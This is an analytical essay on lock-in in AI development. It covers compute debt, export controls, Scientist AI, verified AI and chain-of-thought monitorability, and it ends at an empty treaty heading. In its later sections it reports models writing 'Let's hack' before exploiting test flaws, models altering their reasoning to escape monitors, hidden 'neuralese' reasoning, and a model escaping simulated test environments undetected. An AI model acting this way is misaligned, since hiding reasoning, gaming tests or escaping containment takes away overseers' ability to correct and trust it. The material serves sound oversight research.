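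Training and funding hold researchers to established methods in much the same way. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) describes how doctoral students spend years mastering existing techniques, and how funders ask for preliminary results, which are easier to get with those techniques. Mabrok concludes that today's scientific knowledge is almost certainly not the best that the same effort could have produced. That conclusion is hard to test, like the claim about neglected electric cars.

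Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, can add to a method's lead. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that once a method looks best, more researchers study and tune it, and its scores rise further. Many tests also penalise caution. Suppose two models each know 70 answers in a 100-question exam with four options per question. One leaves the other 30 questions blank and scores 70, while the other guesses and scores 77.5 on average. An AI designed to abstain when unsure would therefore look worse. Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer would remove the advantage of guessing, and would be far cheaper than designing a chip.

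### Data centres and debt

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The industry is borrowing heavily to pay such bills. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers's November 2026 Reuters report, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* gives a wider total of about $450 billion by early September, which Morgan Stanley put at more than double the figure for all of 2025. JP Morgan analysts expect about $4.1 trillion of debt-funded AI investment between 2026 and 2030.

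Money already spent is not in itself a reason to stay on a path. If a data centre can run the new method, the company can keep using it, and if it can't, the money is gone whatever the company does next. Debt matters because the payments continue during the switch. A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, $6 billion in running costs and $3 billion in debt payments has a surplus of $1 billion a year. If it adopts a safer method that reduces its revenue by a fifth for two years, it runs a shortfall of $1 billion in each of those years. Without the debt, it would still have a yearly surplus of $2 billion.

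The Bank of England is concerned about how these debts connect companies, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) notes fears about Nvidia backing the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain. If several firms depend on one another's payments, one firm's change of method could endanger the rest, which gives them a reason to discourage it.

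The same debts could also end the boom. The Bank warned that share prices depend heavily on AI delivering the expected profits. A crash might leave cheap chips and unemployed engineers for people pursuing other approaches, but it would probably also cut funding for AI research of every kind. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found little evidence so far that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. That finding compares AI with other industries, so it leaves open whether one kind of AI crowds out another.

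### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's reports that, by May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code the company approved, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

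These tools probably help most with familiar methods, because they have learned from existing code and work best when a quick test shows whether a change has worked. Unfamiliar methods have less code for the tools to learn from and fewer established tests. If AI doubles the pace of work on transformers but speeds up work on other methods by only a tenth, those methods fall behind faster than before. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects a further dependence, in which whoever controls the AI models and infrastructure gains influence over what others can build as AI takes over software production.

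### Chinese and American methods under export controls

Rivals often end up using the same method because it works. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians at Cambridge dismissed the circulation theory of how wings produce lift, while German engineers used it to design aircraft. Mabrok recounts that the British eventually accepted the theory, although no new evidence had settled the argument. American and Chinese AI developers have similar reasons to converge, since they compete on the same benchmarks and can copy each other's models by distillation. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

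American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that its chips do nearly three times as much calculation per gigabyte. Together, those ratios imply that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the memory ratio is projected to fall to 11 and the calculation ratio to rise to 9, which still implies a gap of about 100 times. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

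Chinese developers have responded with models that need less compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how hardware limits can affect training techniques, running costs and the growth of open models, and reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. It is unclear how much of this the export controls caused. DeepSeek's founder also founded High-Flyer, an algorithmic-trading hedge fund. Such firms often run their own data centres, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits that background with part of DeepSeek's success, so its engineers might have been frugal with chips even without the controls.

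The controls seem to have changed how Chinese companies build large language models without leading them to build alternatives. Huawei's AI chips also specialise in matrix multiplication, so a strong Chinese chip industry would tie AI to the present method in the same way. Looser controls would probably reduce even these differences in engineering. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

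Despite the shortage of chips, the best Chinese open-weight models are only three or four months behind the leading American models. Imported chips explain part of this, and so does the advantage of following, which takes fewer resources than leading. A developer that left the common path would have no leader to copy, so the short gap is a poor guide to how far the change would set it back. But because the gap is so short, an American company that accepted a four-month delay to adopt a safer method could lose its whole lead.

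### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025 and founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop it. The system is meant to predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger in current systems to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A model may acquire it by imitating people's writing or through training that rewards answers for their effect on raters.

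The core of the system is a neural network called the Predictor. Given a statement *y* and some context *x*, it returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from given assumptions and updating them correctly on all the training data. An ordinary language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, so its probabilities reflect what people tend to write.

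Developers would first sort the training data, labeling measurements, computed results and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that someone said something. If a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, the Predictor learns only that an author wrote those words. The truth of a source's claim becomes a latent variable, an unknown that the Predictor must estimate to explain what people said. For hard questions, a second component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor evaluates each one.

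During training, the Predictor is rewarded only for matching a fixed set of data, not for what happens after it answers. LawZero illustrates the reason with the example of a Brazilian footballer asked to forecast a World Cup match. The player can make his forecast come true by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A system rewarded for being right about events it can influence might learn to do the same.

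A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to serious harm. The guardrail compares this with the risk if the system stays silent. If that risk is 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. That exceeds any sensible limit, so the system withholds the prediction.

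Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause harm even behind the guardrail. They group possible Predictors by how closely they match the target:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

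The inequality has been proven, but the claim that *R* and *C* are small has not. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a harmful plan would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in many separate judgments in a coordinated way. For a plan that needs 20 such errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of all 20 is one in 10^20 if the errors are independent, but one in ten if a single blind spot would cause them all. The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. How reassuring the bound is depends on whether errors in large neural networks tend to have common causes, which only experiments can show.

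The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, hazards that the training data fail to reveal, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper gives requirements for sorting the data but no finished method, and it reports no working system. According to LawZero (2026), Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 to train and test core components at scale. The organisation began with about $30 million, according to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*. That would cover about seven hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

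Nobody has measured how much the design would reduce performance. It rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about results in the world, and reinforcement learning has been central to recent progress on agents. Sorting the data would take time, and using the Explainer would make each answer more expensive. Hardware is less of an obstacle because Bengio's short-term plans rely on neural networks, as *AI and World Models* (2026) points out.

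LawZero first wants to attach its guardrail to existing commercial models, a more modest aim than changing AI's development path, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. A staff member says that a wholly new model might come later. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the guardrail could work. When an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and explicit criteria determine whether the agent may proceed, must ask a person or must use a safer fallback. Adding a guardrail would be much cheaper than replacing the agent. It might also strengthen the agent's market position by making it safer to buy.

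### Systems with mathematical guarantees

"Guaranteed safe AI", a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, aims to prove that an AI system is safe or guarantee a probability that it is, rather than only predict that an action is probably safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) summarises the framework as a combination of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how actions change the world, the specification defines what must not happen, and the verifier checks that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows.

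For example, a driverless train might have a top speed of 20 metres per second. In the world model, its brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. The specification requires the train never to hit a stationary obstacle, and its program starts braking when an obstacle is 250 metres ahead. At speed *v* the train stops within *v*²/2 metres, which is at most 200, so the verifier can prove that the program is safe at every permitted speed, whereas testing could cover only some of the cases. But if wet leaves on the rails halve the braking force, the train needs 400 metres to stop from top speed and hits the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but the world model's assumption about the brakes was wrong.

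Most of what people want from AI is harder to describe mathematically than a braking train. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) gives four conditions under which a proof makes a deployed system safe. One is that the verifier accepts only valid proofs, and another is that the mathematical definition of safety captures what people mean by safety. The second condition is easy enough to meet when safety means avoiding a collision, but very hard when it means, say, giving honest financial advice.

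*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes several lines of research. In one, researchers convert parts of what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that they can verify. Some abilities are lost in the conversion, which the document compares to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but could not write down how they recognise their mother. Other researchers are working on world models with formal guarantees, or building large systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware.

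Engineers already have proofs for some conventional software, including an operating-system kernel and a compiler. Since 2024, AI has become very good at finding proofs, as OpenAI's published mathematics shows. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and simple, reliable software can do the checking, so a developer could let an untrusted AI search for the proof and trust only the checker.

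*Proof-Carrying Contracts* uses this approach for agents. Before an agent carries out a protected operation, it must supply a proof that the operation respects an agreed contract. An agent with a $500 budget, for example, would have to prove that a payment keeps total spending below the limit. The method needs no model of how the agent thinks, but it must account for every relevant change, including changes the agent didn't make. If someone else can spend from the same account, the proof may no longer protect the budget. *Containment Verification* (2026) also seeks machine-checked guarantees that hold whatever the model does. Such methods restrict the neural network's actions without changing the network itself, so they fit the present path more easily than the original plan to verify the whole system.

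*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. An AI that acted only when it had a proof of safety would therefore refuse some safe actions. The theorem doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It may hardly matter for a train or a payment system. A general assistant would run into trouble much earlier, because there is no specification of safe behaviour to check its actions against.

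### Many narrow tools

Developers could divide the work of a general agent among tools that each do one thing, instead of trying to make the one agent safe. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this called "expert orchestration". Models called judges rate other models on qualities such as factual accuracy or legality. A router then breaks each request into parts and sends each part to a suitable model, taking price and speed into account. A legal question might go to a model trained on recent cases, and simple arithmetic to a small, cheap one.

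Narrow tools should be easier to test, because they accept fewer kinds of input and it is clearer what counts as a right answer. Engineers can also fix one tool without affecting the others, while a correction to a large general model may make it worse at something else. Thousands of specialist models already exist, so the approach needs no new chips and would let smaller developers contribute.

Quirke and colleagues justify using several judges by citing Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about majority votes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Judges trained on similar data, or distilled from the same model, may well share mistakes.

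Narrow tools can also act as a general agent when combined. A router that can call a planner, a programmer and a web browser in turn might do most of what a general agent does, including the harmful things. For safety purposes, the tools stay narrow only if something limits what they can do together. Quirke's proposal still allows general models, since its router may choose them.

Six of the position paper's ten authors work at Martian, a company that builds model routers. The paper cites research in which combined models outperform single ones, but it does not show a collection of specialists matching the leading agents on projects that take a person a whole day. Specialists may do worst on such projects, because each handover can lose part of the context. Quirke and colleagues partly blame the market position of specialist models on users' habit of going to a single "do-everything" interface.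 That habit could be a form of lock-in, or users may find one capable assistant more useful than many separate tools.

### The case against lock-in

AI developers change their methods when they see a gain. OpenAI's main source of improvement seems to have changed twice in about four years, and competitors copied its reasoning models within months. These changes are good evidence that developers are not locked into a particular way of training. But they all kept large neural networks and the chips that run them, so they are weak evidence about how easily developers could move to methods that need different hardware.

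Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, for different tests and levels of performance. Some of the decline may come from investors subsidising users.

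Falling prices can help or hurt a newcomer. If a safer method cost ten times as much as the usual one for the same result, and both prices fell 13-fold a year, the safer method would reach today's usual price in about 11 months, but the usual method would still cost a tenth as much. In this respect the price trend looks like the increasing returns in Arthur's model. But when the usual method costs four hundredths of a cent, the safer one costs less than half a cent, and many customers would hardly notice the difference. A hospital might gladly pay it, though a company that runs millions of agents all day might not.

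Automated research could make neglected methods much easier to explore. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, a leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, provided the AI costs no more to run than today's systems. They list new paradigms among the advances that automated research might produce. AI systems could also rewrite software for unfamiliar chips, which would make developers less dependent on CUDA.

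The main constraint may then be compute for experiments. Small trials are cheap, but Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether they reveal what works at the largest scale. Researchers have years of results from transformers of many sizes to guide them, but they would have to build up that record for a new method, and the largest trials would be expensive. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a projection that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion each by 2027. Companies also choose what their automated researchers work on, and a company in a race has little reason to assign them to a method that might succeed only after its rivals have won.

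### Whether the alternatives lost on merit

The history of neural networks supports the view that better methods win in the end. In the 1980s, rule-based AI had the popular programming languages, most of the researchers, and machines built for it. Neural networks had none of these advantages and still displaced it. On this view, chipmakers specialised in matrix multiplication because neural networks had worked well, and they would design chips for any other method that showed comparable results.

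Developments since Hooker's essay have strengthened this case. In 2020 Hooker questioned how long larger networks would keep improving results, and noted that training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million or more. Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure in under three hours, and its models have continued to improve. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the scaling of compute the key to AI progress. Investors are right to see merit in a method that so reliably turns money into ability.

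But the same history shows that a good method can be neglected for decades. When neural networks did succeed, they depended on chips that video gamers had paid for. A method that needs hardware with no existing market might be neglected for longer. The delay matters more if the dominant method becomes dangerous in the meantime.

The argument from merit also fits some alternatives better than others. Rule-based AI had a long and well-funded trial. Customers can choose between narrow tools and general models every day, and they mostly choose the general models. Epoch AI found in November 2026, though, that even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not do Epoch's own work tasks to the standard it expects of employees. Scientist AI has not lost any such contest, because nobody has built a full version. Verified systems have succeeded in a few areas where failure is expensive and safety is easy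 to define, but nobody has tried them as general assistants.

Customers and investors also judge a system mainly by what it can do for its price. A safer method could fail commercially even if its total benefits were larger, because many of the people it spared an accident would never have paid for it. To find out whether such a method exists, someone would have to train a Predictor and an ordinary model with the same compute and compare their abilities and failures. LawZero's tests on computers donated by Nvidia could be a first step, though at a small fraction of the leading companies' scale.

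## Readable or hidden reasoning, a choice AI developers face together

The leading AI models already write out a chain of thought that people or other programs can inspect for signs of trouble, so readable reasoning doesn't have to catch up with existing products, as a safer kind of AI that hasn't been built yet would. Developers now have to decide whether to keep building models this way or let more of the reasoning happen in internal numbers, which nobody can read reliably. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or informally "neuralese". It might be cheaper, and a developer that refused to use it might lose customers to one that did.

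### How models came to reason in words

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, perhaps around 100 in a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A word enters at the bottom, each layer works on the results of the layer below, and the top layer produces the next word. Each layer can also use what the layers below it calculated for earlier words, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a word. If a problem needs more successive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results.

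A model multiplying 47 by 86, for example, might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760, then that 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two to get 4,042. By 2022 researchers had found that models gave better answers when users asked them to think aloud. Researchers later trained models to do this well, and in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist dates the first convincing results to mid-2023.

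OpenAI rewarded only the outcome of the reasoning, so training gave the model no direct incentive to make the reasoning look innocent. When the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly so that it could keep training this way. A company whose customers can read the reasoning will want to make it presentable, and a model trained to write presentable reasoning may stop revealing what leads to its answers.

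*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory. On easier ones, it may still tend to write out its reasoning. The need is the better safeguard, because a change in training can remove the tendency. Models that exploited a flaw in a test have often written "Let's hack" or something similarly explicit beforehand, and an automated monitor can flag such a phrase before the model acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* finds that monitoring the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

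The text is still an incomplete record. A model can do part of its reasoning in internal numbers and write down only the harmless part, and some dangerous actions take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend treating the reading of this text as one of several layers of protection.

### What hidden reasoning would change

A model built for latent reasoning would send its top layer's result straight back to the bottom layer as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, without first turning it into a word. A vector can carry far more information than a word. A model that chooses from 100,000 words and word fragments conveys at most about 17 bits with each one it writes, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A vector of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much.

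Much of that room may hold nothing useful, so the practical advantage is smaller. But suppose a model's internal numbers give a patient a 60% chance of flu, a 30% chance of pneumonia and a 10% chance of something rarer. If the model writes "probably flu", it leaves out the other two possibilities unless it adds more words. A vector could pass on all three at once, but a doctor checking the model's work would see only a column of numbers.

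Developers can also move only part of a model's reasoning out of readable text. One technique, recurrent depth, runs the same layers more than once before the model writes each word. In early September 2026 *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the technique is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety to date.

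Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses the technique. He replied that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI says it is committed to keeping that reasoning interpretable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the Korbak paper a year earlier. That paper suggested that a developer who deploys a model whose architecture lacks readable reasoning should document the decision in the system card, the safety report published with a model.

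### Why one developer can't easily hold out

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025), a paper for the think tank IAPS, treats keeping models' reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers did it, but each may fear that its rivals won't. The paper calls what a developer loses by keeping its models' reasoning readable the "monitorability tax".

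Suppose a task costs a developer $1.00 with readable reasoning and 80 cents with hidden reasoning. If only one developer keeps its reasoning readable, it must charge more than its rivals or earn less. If every developer does, they all pay $1.00, none loses business to another, and customers bear the extra 20 cents.

Readable reasoning also benefits the developer that pays for it, because its engineers can use the reasoning to find faults and to notice when a test has gone wrong. If that benefit is worth more than 20 cents a task, the developer will keep the reasoning readable whatever its rivals do. If it is worth less, the developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma.

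Nobody knows how much efficiency developers give up by keeping reasoning readable, and nobody can measure it properly until a model with hidden reasoning outperforms the best readable ones. In an informal 2025 poll of technical safety researchers, the median guess was that hidden reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reached human level, though the guesses varied enormously. At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of a given level of performance falls by a fifth in about a month and tenfold in about eleven months. A developer might accept being a month behind for the sake of safety, but eleven months is longer than the American companies' lead over the best Chinese open-weight model.

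### Voluntary promises, national rules or a treaty

Delaney and colleagues argue that the choice of policy depends on how the tax compares with the benefit to society. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement between companies may be enough, because each needs only some assurance about the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended something close to this in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief* advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers.

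However, the advice applies only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override it. Developers have little temptation to hide reasoning when all else is equal. They need a commitment that holds when hiding it is cheaper, and this advice does not apply then. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish account of the American coverage, reports that OpenAI had adopted recurrent depth by September and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed it.

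National rules make more sense if the progress lost by keeping reasoning readable is large enough to make developers break a promise to do so, but still smaller than the public benefit. According to Mynet, Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that legislation may be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom. A law would put every domestic developer at the same disadvantage, but it would not bind foreign ones. If readable reasoning set American companies back by a month, they could accept the delay and stay ahead of Chinese competitors who used hidden reasoning. If it set them back by eleven months, they would lobby against the law or move the research abroad.

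An international agreement becomes necessary in that situation. The American and Chinese governments would both have to conclude that readable reasoning is important to their own safety, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. They share an interest in this, since a Chinese agent that misbehaves unnoticed is likely to do so first in a Chinese company. They might still disagree about how much performance developers give up by keeping reasoning readable, and the country whose developers gained most from hidden reasoning would have the least reason to sign.

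If the tax exceeds the benefit, none of these policies is worth having. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend some steps that would be useful either way. Developers should publish tests of how well others can monitor their models, and governments should prepare the means to verify a rule before they need the rule. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures, in case the effort to preserve the present one fails.

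### Measuring how much reasoning a design can hide

A rule about hidden reasoning needs a way to measure it. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform without any intermediate step in readable text.

If each layer counts as one step, which is cruder than the real measure, an ordinary model with 100 layers has a depth of 100. Running the layers twice before each word makes the depth 200. Sending the model's vector back to the bottom layer 1,000 times before it writes anything makes the depth about 100,000. An ordinary model also goes through 100,000 steps to write 1,000 words, but it produces a word that people can read after every 100 steps.

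Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the Astra reports, asks companies to disclose roughly how this depth varies across their models. The disclosures would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company, which cost much less to abandon than finished products. To protect trade secrets, a company could report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's. Outside evaluators could check the figure without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false statements.

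Redwood also wants each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against readability, and to reveal roughly how much of its research goes into architectures that could hide more reasoning. Rivals could then tell early if a company was moving toward hidden reasoning, which matters if each would keep its models' reasoning readable as long as the others did.

Depth has limits as a measure. It is the most reasoning a design could hide, and a model may use little of that capacity. Measuring depth can also miss agents that share internal numbers with one another, since some ways of sharing add hardly any depth. And a better-trained model may do more with the same number of steps. Redwood therefore suggests also measuring how well a model performs when it isn't allowed to write out any reasoning. If a new method raises that score by more than is usual for a given gain in overall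 ability, the method is probably shifting reasoning from written to hidden.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a wider set of indicators. Besides outside access to the reasoning and basic facts about the architecture, it asks for evidence on:

- naturalness, or whether the text reads like ordinary language
- faithfulness, or whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer
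- detection, or how often a monitor catches misbehaviour
- uplift, or how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning

Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that each indicator had been disclosed by at least one of them, but none had disclosed them all. Common tests would make the disclosures easier to compare. OpenAI took a step towards such tests in April 2026 by releasing most of its test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

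Pachocki has said that OpenAI is discussing practical standards with outside institutions, but Al Bayan's *نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي.. الخصم والحكم!*, drawing on Axios reporting, notes that no body is clearly responsible for writing or supervising them.

### Whether a ban could be defined and enforced

Safety researchers who favour a binding rule disagree about what it should forbid. Some would ban the architecture. Serial depth has a mathematical definition, so a rule could set a ceiling, for example three times the depth of GPT-4. Astra would fall under that ceiling, by Pachocki's figure, while a model that looped its vector a thousand times would exceed it by a factor of hundreds. With a gap that wide, the rule could work even if experts disagreed about the exact limit. Some critics of Astra would allow no increase at all, because they think a company that has given up a little readability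 for performance will find it easier to give up more.

Others would regulate what a model can do undetected. Under one proposal, a company could use a model internally only if testers, after trying hard to bring out its abilities, could not get it to complete difficult acts of sabotage without a monitor catching it. The company could meet this requirement however it liked, including by learning to read the model's internal numbers. Such a rule would not restrict a harmless architecture, but it would cover an ordinary transformer that had become too good at reasoning without words.

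The objection is mostly about timing. Nobody can run the test until the model is trained, and by then the company has spent a lot of money and wants to release it. Its staff would argue over how hard the testers should have tried and whether a patched monitor was good enough, and most of the pressure would be towards release. People who read a model's reasoning also sometimes find problems they weren't looking for, while tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody thought of in advance.

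Supporters of the test reply that a company will give up a technique more readily once it has evidence of harm. But that evidence may arrive slowly. Suppose unwritten reasoning improves by 30% with each generation of ordinary models and 50% with each generation of a new architecture. After one generation the new models are only 15% ahead, which testers could easily mistake for noise. After four they are 77% ahead, and by then the company may have built its software, chips and training methods around them. This is Arthur's timing problem again, because the rule becomes harder to adopt as the evidence for it grows.

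A combined rule could cap depth before training and require tests of the finished model. Enforcement would still be uneven. Outsiders could check most of the best Chinese models directly, because their weights are open and anyone can inspect their design, but for closed American models they would depend on interviews and company records. Private prototypes would be hard to check in either country.

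### Readability is weakening without a change of architecture

An agreement about architecture would address only one of the four threats to readable reasoning that Korbak and colleagues listed in 2025. The other three come from training. Heavier reinforcement learning may let a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary language, developers may train the reasoning directly, and training the model's visible answers may affect its reasoning indirectly.

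Later evidence supports the longer list. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, published its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

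The institute tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. If Astra uses recurrent depth, the technique may explain part of the jump, but the test can't separate its effect from that of Astra's better training.

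In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, but so does better pre-training. Pachocki also lists better pre-training among the reasons OpenAI can rely less on its models' written reasoning, since it has made the models much smarter even when they write nothing down.

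Models have also gained more control over their written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests on passages of about 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Months earlier, OpenAI had described low scores on such tests as good news for monitoring. Wang and colleagues find that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. UK AISI's results are a little more reassuring, because models still struggle to sustain this control over tens of thousands of words. The tests involve explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often a model alters its reasoning in ordinary use.

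Monitoring only a model's actions is a weaker fallback than it used to be. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the least secure of UK AISI's simulated test environments, it succeeded in 45% of runs without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

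Mills (2026) observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models can become harder to monitor while behaving better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the warnings came from monitors that read the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be because the monitors could see less of Astra's reasoning.

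This weakens the case for an agreement on architecture alone. Developers could follow it fully and still lose much of what they now learn from reading their models' reasoning, though they would lose it more slowly. Better training has so far let models do more between one word and the next, while a fully recurrent design could remove the need to write anything. Some of the loss may also be reversible. Pachocki thinks a better understanding of training could make the reasoning more readable again, and that monitors that see both the text and the model's internal numbers could make up for some of the loss.

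A rule could also outlive its usefulness. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to protect today's form of reasoning might hinder better approaches, such as training models to reason more safely. States that wanted a ceiling on depth could tie it to the uplift that monitors get from reading the text. It would stay in force while that uplift was large, and the parties would review it once monitors did about as well without the text. Developers would then bear the monitorability tax only while it improved safety, provided somebody outside the companies measured the uplift.

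## Treaties that limit dangerous development, and how they are verified

A ceiling on hidden reasoning would restrict one property of AI models but still let developers make them as large as they liked. States could instead limit the dominant path itself, usually by capping the compute that anyone may use to train a model. In the earlier example of technologies A and B, the subsidy needed to move everyone to B grew as A gained adopters. If researchers needed several years to get B ready, limiting A in the meantime would keep the subsidy from growing.

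A treaty can give a safer method more time to develop only if its limits exempt that method. A cap on every method would slow the safer one along with the dangerous one, and might slow the safer one more if researchers still needed large experiments to show that it works. The most detailed draft treaty is meant to stop superintelligence by any method, so any extra time for alternatives is a side effect.

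### A draft treaty to halt development

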